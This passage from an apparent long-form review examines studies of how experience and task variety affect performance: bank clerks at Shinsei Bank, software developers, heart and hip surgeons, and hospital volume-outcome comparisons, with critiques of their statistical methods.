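Staats and Gino suggest that skill keeps growing while effort fades, which would explain why a clerk gets slower at a task she has done 7,000 times. The bank paid clerks by the hour, set no quotas and gave no bonuses for speed, so a bored clerk had little reason to hurry.

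The Saturday results support this explanation. Clerks could go home on Saturdays once they finished their work, and tasks took about 15% less time than on Mondays, after controlling for workload and other factors. Clerks evidently could work faster when they had a reason to. But the records don't measure boredom, and a drop in effort is only one possible cause of a U-shaped curve.

Whether experience has carried over depends on why performance improved. If a clerk learns at one stage to read a form before she starts typing, and then does the same at another, her experience has carried over. Her times could also improve merely because she is glad of the change, without any transfer. The Go experiment helped to separate these possibilities by including an unrelated game, cribbage, but the bank study had no such comparison. Staats and Gino counted all 17 stages as related because each involved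 examining or entering data for a home loan, so their results don't show how unrelated work affects performance.

They also did not measure how similar the stages were. Typing data from one page of an application is nearly the same job as typing it from the next, but deciding whether to approve the loan is rather different. The model combines all the stages in one count, so the average could hide strong transfer between similar stages and almost none between dissimilar ones.

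### Getting better at switching

One benefit of variety is easier to interpret. Clerks were slower just after the software moved them to another stage, but this delay shrank as they gained experience with switching. The published coefficients imply that a clerk switching for the first time took about 14% longer than usual on her next task, or about 23 seconds more on a task of average length. After 400 switches, which was about average, the delay was between 9% and 10%. It was smallest, at about 5%, after around 1,500 switches and then began to rise, though few of the recorded tasks came from clerks who had switched that many times.

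In Rogers and Monsell's experiment with letters and digits, switching tasks slowed people by a fraction of a second. The clerks had to remember a whole procedure, and even their second task after a switch took about 6% longer than usual. But only about 7% of tasks came straight after a switch, so switching accounted for roughly 1% of working time. That lost time alone would give a manager little reason to keep everyone at one stage.

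A specialist never has to switch tasks, so she doesn't learn how. But Staats and Gino counted all switches together, so it is unclear whether clerks got better at switching in general or only at moving between particular stages. Only the general skill would help a clerk whom the software sent to a stage she had never worked on.

### The status of the bank study

Readers may question the paper's reliability because Francesca Gino is one of its two authors. A Harvard committee that examined four of her other studies found that she had committed research misconduct, according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report on Francesca Gino* (2024). She denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed her claims against Harvard but emphasized that he was not ruling on whether she had committed misconduct, as Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses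 Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*.

The bank study is not one of the four. Bradley Staats, Gino's co-author on the study, said she was not involved in collecting its data. He reported this to Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in Gino's papers. The site publishes such answers without checking them.

### Same, related and unrelated software

Software work lets researchers compare longer and more skilled tasks. Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa analysed more than 14 years of records from a telecommunications firm, where developers worked on requests to change parts of a large product. They distinguished experience with the same system, related systems and unrelated systems for individuals, groups and the organizational units that produced whole releases.

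Individual developers gained most from experience with the same system, while experience with related systems mattered more for groups and organizational units. Experience with unrelated systems mattered least at all three levels. A theory of shared elements would predict this ranking, but the bank study could not have shown it because it had no category for unrelated work.

Related experience matters more to groups than to individuals, probably in part because a group's task includes more of the related work. A developer who fixes a fault alone needs to know the peculiarities of one system, but a group making a larger change has to anticipate how the change will affect neighbouring systems, and members who have worked on those systems can warn the others. Even the "unrelated" systems belonged to the same firm and involved the same kind of work, so a developer moving between them could use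 the same tools and ask the same colleagues for help.

In *A Matter of Balance*, Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan (2009) followed 88 people through 5,711 software maintenance tasks. They found that too much variety impeded learning, and that a balance between specialization and variety produced the best results.

The 88 people in the software study completed an average of only 65 tasks each, fewer than a Shinsei clerk did in a day. That may explain much of the apparent difference between the two studies. A clerk who divides 10,000 tasks between four stages still does 2,500 at each, enough to get well past the steep part of the learning curve. A programmer who divides 65 tasks between eight parts of a program does about eight on each, and may have to work out again how a part fits together each time she returns to it. The amount of variety people can take on without hurting their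 performance therefore seems to depend on how many repetitions they will get.

The same problem may appear in the bank records. Staats and Gino added a measure of how widely each clerk's past work was spread across stages. A wider spread was associated with slower work overall, but also with more benefit from each additional task at the stage being measured. They estimated that this benefit outweighed the slowdown only after about 6,600 tasks at that stage, which is more than the number of faults most programmers will ever fix in one part of a program.

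The bank study is still stronger evidence in one respect, because the Shinsei software left managers much less room to choose who did each task. In software services, managers can give a difficult fault to the person most likely to fix it, and a programmer may have wide experience because people kept asking for her help. Statistical corrections can reduce this bias, but they depend on what the researchers know about how managers made their choices.

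### When the manager has the experience

The studies described so far measure the experience of workers or groups of workers. In *Capturing the Benefits of Worker Specialization*, Madiedo, Chandrasekaran and Salvador (2020) also measured the experience of managers. They analysed 39,162 software service tasks that 310 employees of a large technology company carried out under 92 managers over nearly four years, and interviewed managers and workers. The employees maintained business software with separate modules for areas such as sales and finance.

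The researchers measured a manager's experience by the number of tasks she had supervised, and the organization's by the number it had completed in the same area. Highly specialized workers were the most likely to be bored. Among them, when the organization had little experience, those under a manager who had supervised 3,300 tasks took 26% less time than those under one who had supervised 85. When the organization had a lot of experience, the difference was 9% and not statistically significant.

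The interviews suggest what the managers had learned. New managers tended to interfere in technical details, which caused stress and conflict. Experienced managers knew which workers would put more effort into a dull task if someone praised them in public, and which would rather have flexible hours. This knowledge carries over from one software module to another because it is mostly about people. The interviews also fit the boredom explanation of the U-shaped curve, since a manager who can keep a specialist interested may provide some of the benefit that variety provided at the bank.

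This mattered less where the organization knew the task well, probably because such an organization has standard procedures and a good idea of how long a job should take, so even a new manager can see when someone is falling behind. Madiedo and colleagues conclude that a manager's experience can partly substitute for the organization's.

In this study, "little experience" means 1,464 completed tasks, all of them software maintenance, which the company had been doing for years. The results therefore don't show that experienced managers are most valuable when an organization does something entirely new. Experienced managers had an advantage only with highly specialized workers. The researchers also didn't assign managers at random. They used a selection model to reduce the resulting bias, but a manager who has supervised 3,300 tasks may have kept her job that long because she was good at it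 from the start.

In this kind of work, performance can improve fairly slowly with experience. Madiedo and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kim and colleagues of front-line staff at a university's computer help centre, who solved problems 6.7% faster each time their experience doubled. When people improve this slowly, a little boredom or a better manager can easily outweigh what they gain from more repetition.

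### Fast work and rare mistakes

All these studies measure productivity, mostly by the time a task takes. Time is a sensible measure for a mortgage form because the bank checked for mistakes separately. Two clerks typed the same data, and the computer compared their entries. If the entries differed, two more clerks repeated the task, until two entries agreed. The system rejected only about 3% of the work. Staats and Gino note that quality was high and varied little, so they could learn almost nothing about whether variety made clerks more careful.

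Rejected entries also took about a third longer than accepted ones, so hurried typing does not seem to have been the main cause of errors. More likely, some forms were hard to read, and these took longer and produced more mistakes. So even at the bank, a clerk's average speed is a poor guide to how she would handle a difficult case.

At the final approval stage, the computer showed each part of an application in green if it clearly met the bank's standard, red if it clearly failed and yellow if it was marginal. A clerk could approve or reject clear cases and send marginal ones to a manager. The researchers had no data on what the manager did. A clerk could therefore become very quick at clear cases without her records showing any improvement in judging marginal ones. The records also stop when the clerk finishes the task, but the bank may not find out for years whether the borrower can repay.

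Practice may even make people worse at noticing unusual cases. Madiedo and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Dyer-Smith and Wesson in which ships' watch-keepers and data-entry clerks became less engaged, and took longer to notice and correct errors, as they gained expertise through repetition. Practice on Luchins's water-jar puzzles had a similar effect, but anyone who measured performance only on the ordinary problems would have missed it.

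Slow work and serious mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose variety cut the time a clerk spent on each of 10,000 tasks by 14%, which is more than the table implies. The bank would gain about 64 hours of work. One bad mortgage could easily cost more than that, so a small increase in the chance of a serious mistake would cancel the benefit. The increase might not show up in the records. If such a mistake happened once in 50,000 tasks, there would be about 12 in all 598,393 tasks, too few to tell whether clerks with varied work made more or fewer of them than specialists.

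The bank results might also understate the value of related experience for rare tasks. A Shinsei clerk could usually get more focal experience by staying on the same task. Someone who faces a rare emergency may never have dealt with one before, so the useful comparison is between related experience and none. Even if a related case helps only a third as much as a focal one, a hundred related cases could help a person with no focal cases a good deal.

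But that calculation depends on the related cases teaching what the emergency requires. At the bank, most of the work at each stage was typing and reading forms, skills a clerk could carry from one stage to the next. The hard part of a rare task may be something that routine work doesn't involve, such as recognizing that the usual procedure doesn't apply. Completion times for routine work can't show whether people have learned to do that. Researchers need records of tasks that sometimes go badly wrong, with outcomes serious enough that someone writes them down. Heart surgery provides such records.

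## Surgeons' case records

Kc and Staats obtained the records of every heart operation in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009, including 6,516 beating-heart bypasses by 71 surgeons. For each bypass, the researchers could see who operated, at which hospital, which heart operations the surgeon had already done since the records began, and whether the patient died in hospital within 30 days. The average risk of death was about 3.5%, which implies roughly 230 deaths, enough to study.

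### Which steps carry over

In a conventional bypass, a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, stops the heart with a potassium mixture, and the machine usually cools the blood to about 29°C. Stopping and restarting the heart increases the risk of stroke, so surgeons developed the beating-heart version to avoid that risk.

In both operations, the surgeon prepares and sews on a graft, which is a piece of vein from the leg or artery from the chest. Her knowledge of the machine and her working relationship with the perfusionist do not help in the new operation. The theory of shared elements would therefore predict some transfer, but much less than full transfer.

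Kc and Staats's count of related operations also includes some without grafts, on the heart's valves or on the septum, the wall between the heart's two sides.

### What one case is worth

The researchers fitted a logistic regression:

log(odds of death) = −0.00398 × focal cases − 0.00094 × related cases + surgeon + hospital + month + day of the week + patient

The last five terms adjust for things other than experience. The surgeon term gives each surgeon her own baseline, so the model compares her with herself at other times, as the model for the bank's clerks does. The hospital term does the same for hospitals. The month term adjusts for improvements that surgeons across the state shared, such as better instruments. The patient terms include age, sex, diabetes, lung and kidney disease, earlier heart attacks and the number of arteries bypassed.

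Each additional beating-heart bypass was associated with a fall of about 0.4% in the odds of death, and each additional related operation with a fall of about 0.09%. The first fall is about 4.2 times as large as the second. At Shinsei Bank, the equivalent ratio for tasks done on the same day was just under three. The table shows what the surgical coefficients imply for a patient whose risk of death would otherwise be 3.5%.

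| Additional experience | Fall in the odds of death | Patient's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 87 beating-heart bypasses | 29% | 2.5% |
| 87 related operations | 8% | 3.2% |
| 341 related operations | 27% | 2.6% |

The first and last rows each represent one standard deviation, a typical difference between surgeons. Related experience made nearly as much difference in total as focal experience because surgeons had much more of it, averaging 321 related operations and 91 beating-heart bypasses during the study.

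The figure of 4.2 does not measure how much a surgeon's conventional training was worth when she first tried the new operation. Suppose she had done 1,000 conventional bypasses by October 1999. Her count still starts at zero, as it does for a colleague fresh from training, and the surgeon term absorbs whatever difference those 1,000 operations made. The related coefficient reflects only the conventional operations she did afterwards, when her learning curve had probably flattened, while the focal coefficient comes largely from the steep early part of a new curve. Comparing the two therefore probably understates the value of the first few hundred conventional bypasses.

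The related estimate is also less stable than the focal one. When Kc and Staats left out the patient terms, the focal coefficient hardly changed, but the related one shrank to −0.00020, which would make one focal case worth about 20 related ones. When they put the patient terms back and added measures of variety, the related coefficient was −0.00053 and the ratio was about 7. The related estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for patients' health, perhaps because surgeons with more related experience took on sicker patients. If so, their patients may also have been sicker in ways that nobody recorded, and related experience would then help more than estimated.

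The published standard errors make the results look far more certain than they can be. The standard error for related experience is 0.0000036, which would put the estimate more than 260 standard errors from zero. That is hardly possible with about 230 deaths. A rough calculation from the number of deaths and the spread in surgeons' experience gives standard errors of about 0.0002 for related cases and 0.0008 for focal ones, and including the surgeon and month terms would make both larger. With these larger standard errors, the focal effect could well still be distinguishable from zero, and perhaps the related one could too, but the ratio between them could plausibly be 2 or 10 instead of 4.

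### Variety within each kind of surgery

Two surgeons who have each done 100 beating-heart bypasses may have done different mixes of operations. Kc and Staats divided these operations into six sub-tasks: bypasses of one, two, three, or at least four arteries, bypasses combined with valve surgery, and a small group where the number of arteries was missing. They measured variety with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each sub-task's share of a surgeon's cases. A lower score means more variety. A surgeon who has done only single bypasses scores 1, while one who has divided her cases equally among all six sub-tasks scores 6 × (1/6)², or about 0.17.

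As variety in a surgeon's focal work increased, patients did better up to a point and then did worse. The researchers divided related work into four kinds, and patients did best when their surgeon had very little variety in that work or a great deal, and worst in between. The researchers suggest that once a surgeon can work without the machine, bypassing different numbers of arteries teaches her which steps she can combine. They suggest that variety in her related work competes for her attention, although with enough of it she may learn to manage several procedures at once.

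The published coefficients imply two very lopsided curves. Mortality is lowest at a focal score of 0.19, close to the minimum possible score of 0.17, so a surgeon can hardly have too much variety in focal work. For related work, mortality is highest at 0.35, while the average surgeon scored 0.54. Moving from 0.35 to a perfectly even split would reduce the odds of death by less than 2%, whereas moving to a single kind of related operation would halve them. When the researchers separated experience by hospital, both turning points fell just outside the range of possible scores. The evidence therefore mostly favours variety in focal work and concentration in related work, and provides little information about the far ends of the curves.

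Even that simpler pattern may have other causes. Every surgeon has a focal score of 1 after her first beating-heart bypass, and her score usually falls as she does more, so a high score is partly a sign of inexperience. A surgeon with concentrated related work has probably done mostly conventional bypasses, the most common heart operation, while one with varied related work has done more valve repairs. The first surgeon's patients may do better because she has sewn more grafts, whether or not variety is distracting. Kc and Staats had the data to estimate separate coefficients for conventional bypasses and valve operations, which would help to settle this.

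### Experience from another hospital

A surgeon who starts work at a second hospital brings her skills, but the nurses there don't know how she likes to work. Experience is firm-specific if it helps mainly in the organization where a person gained it. To measure this, Kc and Staats divided each surgeon's experience into operations at her current hospital and operations elsewhere. The table gives the change in the log odds of death for each additional case.

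| Experience | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Beating-heart bypasses | −0.00456 | +0.00426 |
| Related operations | −0.00058 | −0.00036 |

About 60% of the benefit of experience with related operations carried over from one hospital to another. Experience with beating-heart bypasses at other hospitals was associated with a higher risk of death, which would be negative transfer if the effect is real.

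Kc and Staats write in their results that focal experience elsewhere was "not significantly related to improved outcomes", but they suggest in their discussion that it may be harmful. They mark the harmful estimate as significant at the 0.1% level in their table, but that depends on another implausibly small standard error. More than half of the surgeons had done no beating-heart bypasses at a second hospital, and the same rough calculation as before gives a standard error of at least about 0.002. The estimate would then be at most about two standard errors from zero, and in the researchers' fullest model it falls to 0.0022. The gap between the two focal coefficients is more convincing than the positive sign of this estimate, so focal experience probably helped less when it came from another hospital, but the study does not establish that it did harm.

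Kc and Staats also found that experience elsewhere slowed a surgeon's learning at her current hospital. In one version of their model, each beating-heart bypass she does there changes the logarithm of her patients' odds of death by −0.00553 + 0.000091 × the number she has done elsewhere. If she has done none elsewhere, the odds fall by about 0.55% with each case. If she has done 30, they fall by about 0.28%, and if she has done 61, they don't fall at all. It is hard to believe that a surgeon with 61 operations elsewhere would learn nothing, and few surgeons had done that many. For related operations, learning would stop after about 630 cases elsewhere in one version of the model and after 76 in another, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

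The researchers' explanation resembles Osgood's account of interference. The second hospital may have equipment from a different manufacturer and a different routine for the same operation, so the surgeon has to suppress habits from the first. General skills such as suturing don't depend on the hospital, and familiarity with a heart-lung machine is useless for beating-heart surgery everywhere, so related experience loses less of its value when she moves.

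Huckman and Pisano (2006) had already found something similar in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*. They studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who practised at more than one hospital (The Financial Express, *Swapping scalpel for healthcare consulting*). According to the abstract (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009), a surgeon's performance at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures she had recently done there, but not with the number she had done elsewhere. General talent is unlikely to explain this difference, because the comparison is between the same surgeon's results at different hospitals. Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that the cause was her familiarity with the hospital's assets, which can include its staff as well as its equipment.

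The Pennsylvania result can be reconciled with the Massachusetts finding that experience with related heart surgery was fairly portable, because the two studies measured different effects. Huckman and Pisano measured how experience affected performance on the same kind of surgery, where knowing the local team and its routines is useful. Kc and Staats measured how experience with conventional surgery affected performance on a different operation, where much of that local knowledge was of no use even at the same hospital. What helps a surgeon with the new operation may be mostly manual skill from conventional surgery, which she can take to another hospital.

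Neither study assigned surgeons to hospitals at random. A surgeon may take more patients to the hospital where her results are already better, in which case her good performance would partly explain her greater experience there.

### Doing fewer other operations

Kc and Staats found that related operations helped, but the largest study of surgeons' specialization seems to show the opposite. In *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States* (2016), Sahni, Dalton and colleagues analysed records of 695,987 patients of 25,152 surgeons from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They examined the same eight operations as *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003), which analysed how often surgeons operate.

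They defined a surgeon's specialization in an operation as its share of all the operations she did. By this measure, a surgeon who does 20 valve replacements and nothing else is 100% specialized, while one who does 40 valve replacements among 100 operations is 40% specialized. The table shows how much lower the risk of death within 30 days was for the most specialized quarter of surgeons than for the least specialized quarter, after adjusting for volume. It also shows the same comparison for volume, after adjusting for specialization. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets, and a negative number means a higher risk.

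| Operation | More specialized | Higher volume |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a neck artery | 28% (0 to 48) | 18% (−19 to 44) |
| Coronary bypass | 15% (4 to 25) | 35% (24 to 44) |
| Heart valve replacement | 46% (37 to 53) | 22% (7 to 34) |
| Repair of an abdominal aneurysm | 42% (29 to 53) | 74% (68 to 79) |
| Removal of lung tissue | 28% (5 to 46) | 4% (−32 to 30) |
| Removal of the bladder | 41% (8 to 63) | −16% (−72 to 23) |
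| Removal of part of the pancreas | 29% (−52 to 68) | 39% (−22 to 70) |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 48% (−17 to 77) | −77% (−261 to 20) |

Specialization was significantly associated with higher survival for the first six operations. The difference ranged from one fewer death for every 334 patients with a blocked neck artery to one fewer for every 36 with an abdominal aneurysm.

If two surgeons do the same number of valve replacements, the more specialized one must do fewer other operations. Taken literally, the results mean that doing other operations makes a surgeon worse at replacing valves. But the count of other operations includes all of them, however unrelated, and Sahni and colleagues leave the effect of similar operations to later research.

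The adjustment for volume is also fairly coarse. Sahni and colleagues divided surgeons into four groups by volume, so their measure of specialization could still pick up differences in volume within each group. The most specialized quarter of surgeons repaired about 15 aneurysms a year and the least specialized about one, although both did about 100 operations in total. The specialists therefore differed mostly in doing more aneurysm repairs, not in doing less of everything else. When Sahni and colleagues used exact figures for both volume and specialization, specialization remained significant for the four heart and artery operations and for lung surgery, but not for bladder removal.

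They also compared different surgeons, whereas Kc and Staats compared each surgeon with herself over time. Surgeons who specialized in valve replacement did 35% of their valve replacements at academic medical centres, compared with 4% for the least specialized surgeons. The researchers adjusted for this, but surgeons who get to specialize at leading hospitals may differ from their colleagues in ways that insurance records don't capture. The researchers say they are not advising surgeons to specialize more, because they have not shown that specialization causes better results.

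Of the eight operations, specialization made the least difference for coronary bypass, where volume made more than twice as much difference. Coronary bypass is also the operation closest to the one studied in Massachusetts, so the conflict with Kc and Staats is weakest there.

Barnes Jewish Hospital's *Surgeon Specialization Affects Mortality* describes another study, based on three years of records from the hospital's own surgical department. The researchers grouped procedures at three levels of detail and calculated the Herfindahl index at each. At the middle level, patients of more specialized surgeons had lower mortality, after adjustment for volume. Conclusions about specialization can thus depend on how narrowly researchers define a task.

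### A new version of a familiar implant

Some experience is specific to details much finer than the type of operation. An artificial hip has four main parts: a stem that goes into the thigh bone, a ball-shaped head on the stem, a liner in which the head moves, and a shell that holds the liner in the pelvis. Manufacturers sell many versions of each part. Ramdas, Saleh and colleagues (2017), in *Variety and Experience*, collected records of 483 hip operations by four surgeons and measured how long each took.

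The first use of certain component versions made an operation at least 32.4% longer, even for experienced surgeons. In Ramdas and colleagues' fullest model, a new stem added about 38% to the operation's length and a new shell about 32%, while new liners and heads made no significant difference. A surgeon's third operation with a given stem still took about 20% longer than the fifth and later ones.

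Surgeons also forgot. For certain parts, operations took about 3.4% longer when the time since the surgeon had last used the same version of the part rose from its median to its 75th percentile. Switching from one familiar version to another had no significant effect, whereas switching stages at Shinsei Bank did. A hospital that stocks many versions therefore slows its surgeons, because they meet more new parts and use each familiar one less often.

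This is incomplete transfer, not negative transfer. Ramdas and colleagues compared surgeons using a new stem with surgeons using a familiar one, not with novices, who would presumably have taken longer with either stem.

The study found no significant benefit from a surgeon's total number of hip operations, but the estimate is too imprecise to be informative. It is compatible with operations becoming 9% faster or 17% slower with each additional 100 cases. The four surgeons were already experienced, so the data can't show what they learned from their first 100 operations.

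A surgeon might also save a new stem for an unusually difficult hip, which would make the stem appear to slow the operation. Ramdas and colleagues checked whether operations that took unexpectedly long were also ones where the surgeon had unexpectedly chosen a new part. The correlation was 0.05 or less and not distinguishable from zero, which suggests that such choices did not distort the results much. However, the results come from only four surgeons, and a longer operation is not necessarily more dangerous.

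### Which patients get which surgeon

When hospitals match difficult cases with experienced surgeons, the benefits of experience become harder to see. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (2026), 12.5% of patients died whether the surgeon was a fully trained consultant or a resident still in training. Among the residents' patients, 12.9% died when a senior colleague supervised and 11.5% when nobody did, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. It probably arose because senior surgeons stayed for the difficult cases, not because supervision was harmful. Taking on difficult cases could also make consultants look no better than residents.

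Planned operations give patients and surgeons more opportunity to choose each other. *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 meta-analysis of hip replacements, found that patients of low-volume surgeons had 1.8 times the odds of dying within three months. For hip fractures, where patients have less time to choose a surgeon, *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures* (2019) found no significant relationship between surgeons' volume and deaths in hospital. Choice may explain some of this difference. Another possible reason is that many people with hip fractures die because they are old and frail, which a better surgeon can do little to change.

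The surgeon term in the Massachusetts model accounts for lasting differences in ability, but not for changes in referrals. If a surgeon improves because of a good training course, for example, cardiologists may send her more patients, and her improvement will look like an effect of her rising case count. A cautious surgeon may also start with patients who have simple blockages and take harder cases later. The model would then understate her learning, unless the records capture everything that makes a patient hard to treat.

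Surgeons also get older as they gain experience. In the meta-analysis *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, mortality was about 14% higher among patients of older surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones. Kc and Staats's surgeon and month terms would together remove a steady effect of ageing, but not a decline that begins late in a career.

Deaths are also so rare that one surgeon's record contains little information. In the national audits in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, surgeons averaged 48 hip replacements each and 0.4% of patients died, so most surgeons would have no deaths to report. In Massachusetts, 230 patients of 71 surgeons died over ten years, or about three per surgeon. Researchers can pool those deaths to estimate an average learning curve, but a surgeon can hardly improve by studying three deaths, particularly if some of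 those patients would have died whoever operated. She must learn mostly from more common events, such as a graft leaking or a heart becoming unstable during surgery, and the researchers had no data on these.

The data also didn't cover anyone else in the operating room. When a surgeon does her 50th beating-heart bypass at a hospital, some of the nurses and anaesthetists may be doing their 50th too, but the model attributes the whole improvement to her. Some of what looks like her firm-specific experience may therefore be her colleagues' experience, which stays with the hospital when she leaves.

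## Comparisons between hospitals

Patients tend to do better at hospitals that perform more operations, a pattern known as the volume-outcome relationship. Researchers who compare hospitals count all the staff's operations together, so they don't have to separate a surgeon's experience from her colleagues'.

How much death rates differ between low-volume and high-volume hospitals depends on the operation. In *Hospital volume and surgical mortality in the United States*, death rates fell as volume rose for all 14 operations studied. After removal of part of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at very-low-volume hospitals and 3.8% at very-high-volume hospitals. After surgery to clear a neck artery, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%.

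*Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery* (Levaillant, Marcilly and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 403 studies, of which 86.6% found a statistically significant relationship between volume and outcome. Studies that find no relationship may be less likely to be published, so the true proportion could be lower. The relationship appeared in 87% of the studies that adjusted for other differences between patients or hospitals, and in 80% of the 25 that adjusted for nothing, so a lack of adjustment does not by itself explain it.

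Researchers usually compare a hospital's volume of one operation with its results in the same operation. If a hospital does many pancreatic operations and few of the patients die, practice with that operation may not be the reason, because the hospital probably also does many other difficult operations and has a large intensive care unit. A better test is whether pancreatic patients also do well at hospitals that do a lot of some other operation. If they do, the relationship between volume and results is not specific to the operation.

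### Five operations in Ontario

Urbach and Baxter (2004) ran this test in *Does it matter what a hospital is “high volume” for?* and said they were the first to do so. They used the records of 31,632 patients in Ontario who had one of five operations between 1994 and 1999. Four of the operations removed all or part of the oesophagus, bowel, pancreas or lung. The fifth repaired an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, before it burst.

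For each operation, the study split the patients into two roughly equal groups by how many of those operations their hospital did, and compared deaths within 30 days. It then split the same patients again by the hospital's volume of each of the other four operations. The table gives the odds ratio for death at high-volume hospitals compared with low-volume ones, adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. Each row is the operation the patients had, and each column is the operation used to classify hospitals as high- or low-volume. A dagger marks odds ratios that are statistically distinguishable from 1.

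| Patients' operation | Oesophagus volume | Bowel volume | Pancreas volume | Lung volume | Aneurysm volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Bowel | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pancreas | 0.48† | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.36† | 0.75 |
| Lung | 0.64† | 0.62† | 0.88 | 0.64† | 0.90 |
| Aneurysm | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64† | 0.62† |

Of the 20 numbers off the diagonal that runs from top left to bottom right, 17 are below 1. If only practice at the same operation mattered, these 20 would be close to 1 and only the numbers on the diagonal would be below 1. Deaths after pancreatic surgery were more closely related to a hospital's volume of lung surgery (0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.57) than to its volume of pancreatic surgery (0.76, 0.44 to 1.32). Urbach and Baxter concluded that the volume-outcome relationship is not specific to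 the operation, and that it might make more sense to move all complex surgery to large hospitals, or to give small hospitals more resources.

The pancreatic result is based on only 66 deaths among 686 patients. High-volume hospitals had 28 of those deaths when Urbach and Baxter classified hospitals by pancreatic surgery, and 19 when they classified them by lung surgery, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.36 comes from a net difference of nine deaths. The two confidence intervals overlap. The gap is also the biggest among 20 such comparisons, and the biggest of many noisy differences is usually exaggerated.

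The measure of pancreatic volume was also crude. Half the patients had surgery at hospitals that did about five or fewer of these operations a year, so a hospital that did six counted as high-volume. The American figures of 16.3% and 3.8%, which compare the lowest-volume and highest-volume hospitals, imply an odds ratio of about 0.2. Pancreatic practice may therefore matter much more than the Ontario estimate suggests.

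One of the comparisons can't be used to judge specificity. When Urbach and Baxter split the oesophageal patients by their hospital's volume of oesophageal surgery, 51 of 328 died at low-volume hospitals and 31 of 285 at high-volume ones. Splitting them by the hospital's volume of lung surgery gave the same four numbers. The two splits of the lung patients also match. Unless someone copied a column by mistake, both measures must have put the same patients in the same groups, so lung surgery volume was bound to predict deaths after oesophageal surgery as well as oesophageal surgery volume did. Urbach and Baxter note that general thoracic surgeons do both operations and may cluster in certain hospitals.

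Less extreme overlap can also mislead. Suppose that only practice at aneurysm repair helps aneurysm patients, and that it multiplies their odds of death by 0.6. Suppose also that 80% of aneurysm patients at hospitals that do many lung operations are at hospitals that also do many aneurysm repairs, compared with 20% of aneurysm patients at other hospitals. Comparing aneurysm patients by how many lung operations their hospital does would then give an odds ratio for death of about 0.74, even though practice at lung surgery had no effect. Researchers usually address this by putting both volumes in one equation, as Kc and Staats did with focal and related operations, but Urbach and Baxter tested each volume separately.

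They argue that overlap can't explain everything. Hospitals' oesophageal and bowel volumes were only weakly correlated (0.17), yet they predicted deaths after oesophageal surgery about equally well, with odds ratios of 0.60 and 0.64. But neither odds ratio is distinguishable from 1. Also, when hospitals were split by bowel volume, 52 of the 329 patients at low-volume hospitals died, and the split by oesophageal volume differs by only one patient and one death. This could be a coincidence, but the two splits may well have put nearly all the oesophageal patients in the same groups.

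Overlap of this kind can make a hospital's lung surgery volume appear to help pancreatic patients, but overlap alone can't make it appear to help them more than pancreatic surgery volume does. So the pancreatic result must come from chance, poor measurement of pancreatic volume, or a real difference in hospitals that do a lot of lung surgery.

The bowel results limit what that something could be. With 18,898 patients and 713 deaths, they are the most precise in the study, and none of the five volumes made a noticeable difference. If big hospitals were better at everything, bowel patients should have benefited too. Perhaps smaller hospitals already have what most of these patients need.

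Volume may still matter in some bowel surgery, despite the Ontario result. *Nationwide in‐hospital mortality rate following rectal resection for rectal cancer*, a German study, found that 5.3% of patients died at hospitals that did about six rectal cancer resections a year, compared with 2.6% at hospitals that did about 53. The Ontario study included colon operations, which may need less specialized skill.

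### A conflicting result from the United States

Allareddy, Allareddy and Konety (2007), in *Specificity of procedure volume and in-hospital mortality association*, reached the opposite conclusion using American hospital records from 2000 to 2003. They studied two cancer-related operations, on the pancreas and the oesophagus, and three on the heart and arteries: coronary bypass, angioplasty (opening a heart artery from the inside) and planned aneurysm repair. They classified hospitals by whether each one met the minimum volumes recommended by the Leapfrog Group, an American organization that rates hospitals.

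For all five procedures, patients were more likely to die at hospitals that fell short of the minimum volume for that procedure. But a hospital's volume of pancreatic or oesophageal surgery made no difference to death rates among its heart and artery patients, and vice versa. Allareddy and colleagues concluded that the relationship between volume and mortality is largely specific to the procedure.

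The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The studies have only three operations in common, and Allareddy and colleagues report effects between their two groups of operations but not within them, so only four comparisons across operations appear in both studies. These pair aneurysm repair with pancreatic or oesophageal surgery, in each direction. The Ontario odds ratios for them are 0.82, 0.89, 0.75 and 0.54, and none is distinguishable from 1. The significant results across operations in Ontario all involve lung surgery or the pairing of pancreatic with oesophageal surgery. The American study did not include lung surgery, and it put pancreatic and oesophageal surgery in the same group, so it reports none of these comparisons.

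This pattern would make sense if experience carried over mainly between similar operations. Removing part of the pancreas and removing the oesophagus are both long cancer operations that involve joining parts of the digestive tract. Angioplasty has little in common with either. But in Ontario, a hospital's volume of lung surgery also predicted deaths after aneurysm repair, which is harder to explain by similarity between the operations.

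Allareddy and colleagues also adjusted for hospital characteristics, whereas Urbach and Baxter adjusted only for the patients' age, sex and other illnesses. If big teaching hospitals have better intensive care and do more of every complex operation, the number of lung operations a hospital does would partly reflect the quality of its intensive care. Adjusting for hospital type would remove much of that effect, and the link between volume and outcomes would look more specific to each operation. So the two studies could disagree about specificity even if hospitals worked the same way in both countries.

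Urbach, Croxford and colleagues (2005), in *How are Volume–Outcome Associations Related to Models of Health Care Funding*, compared studies from the United States and Canada and found that volume-outcome relationships were much less common in Canada, where a single public insurer covers everyone. American hospitals compete more for patients, so a hospital with a good reputation for one operation may attract more patients for that operation. That would strengthen the link between an operation's volume and its own results.

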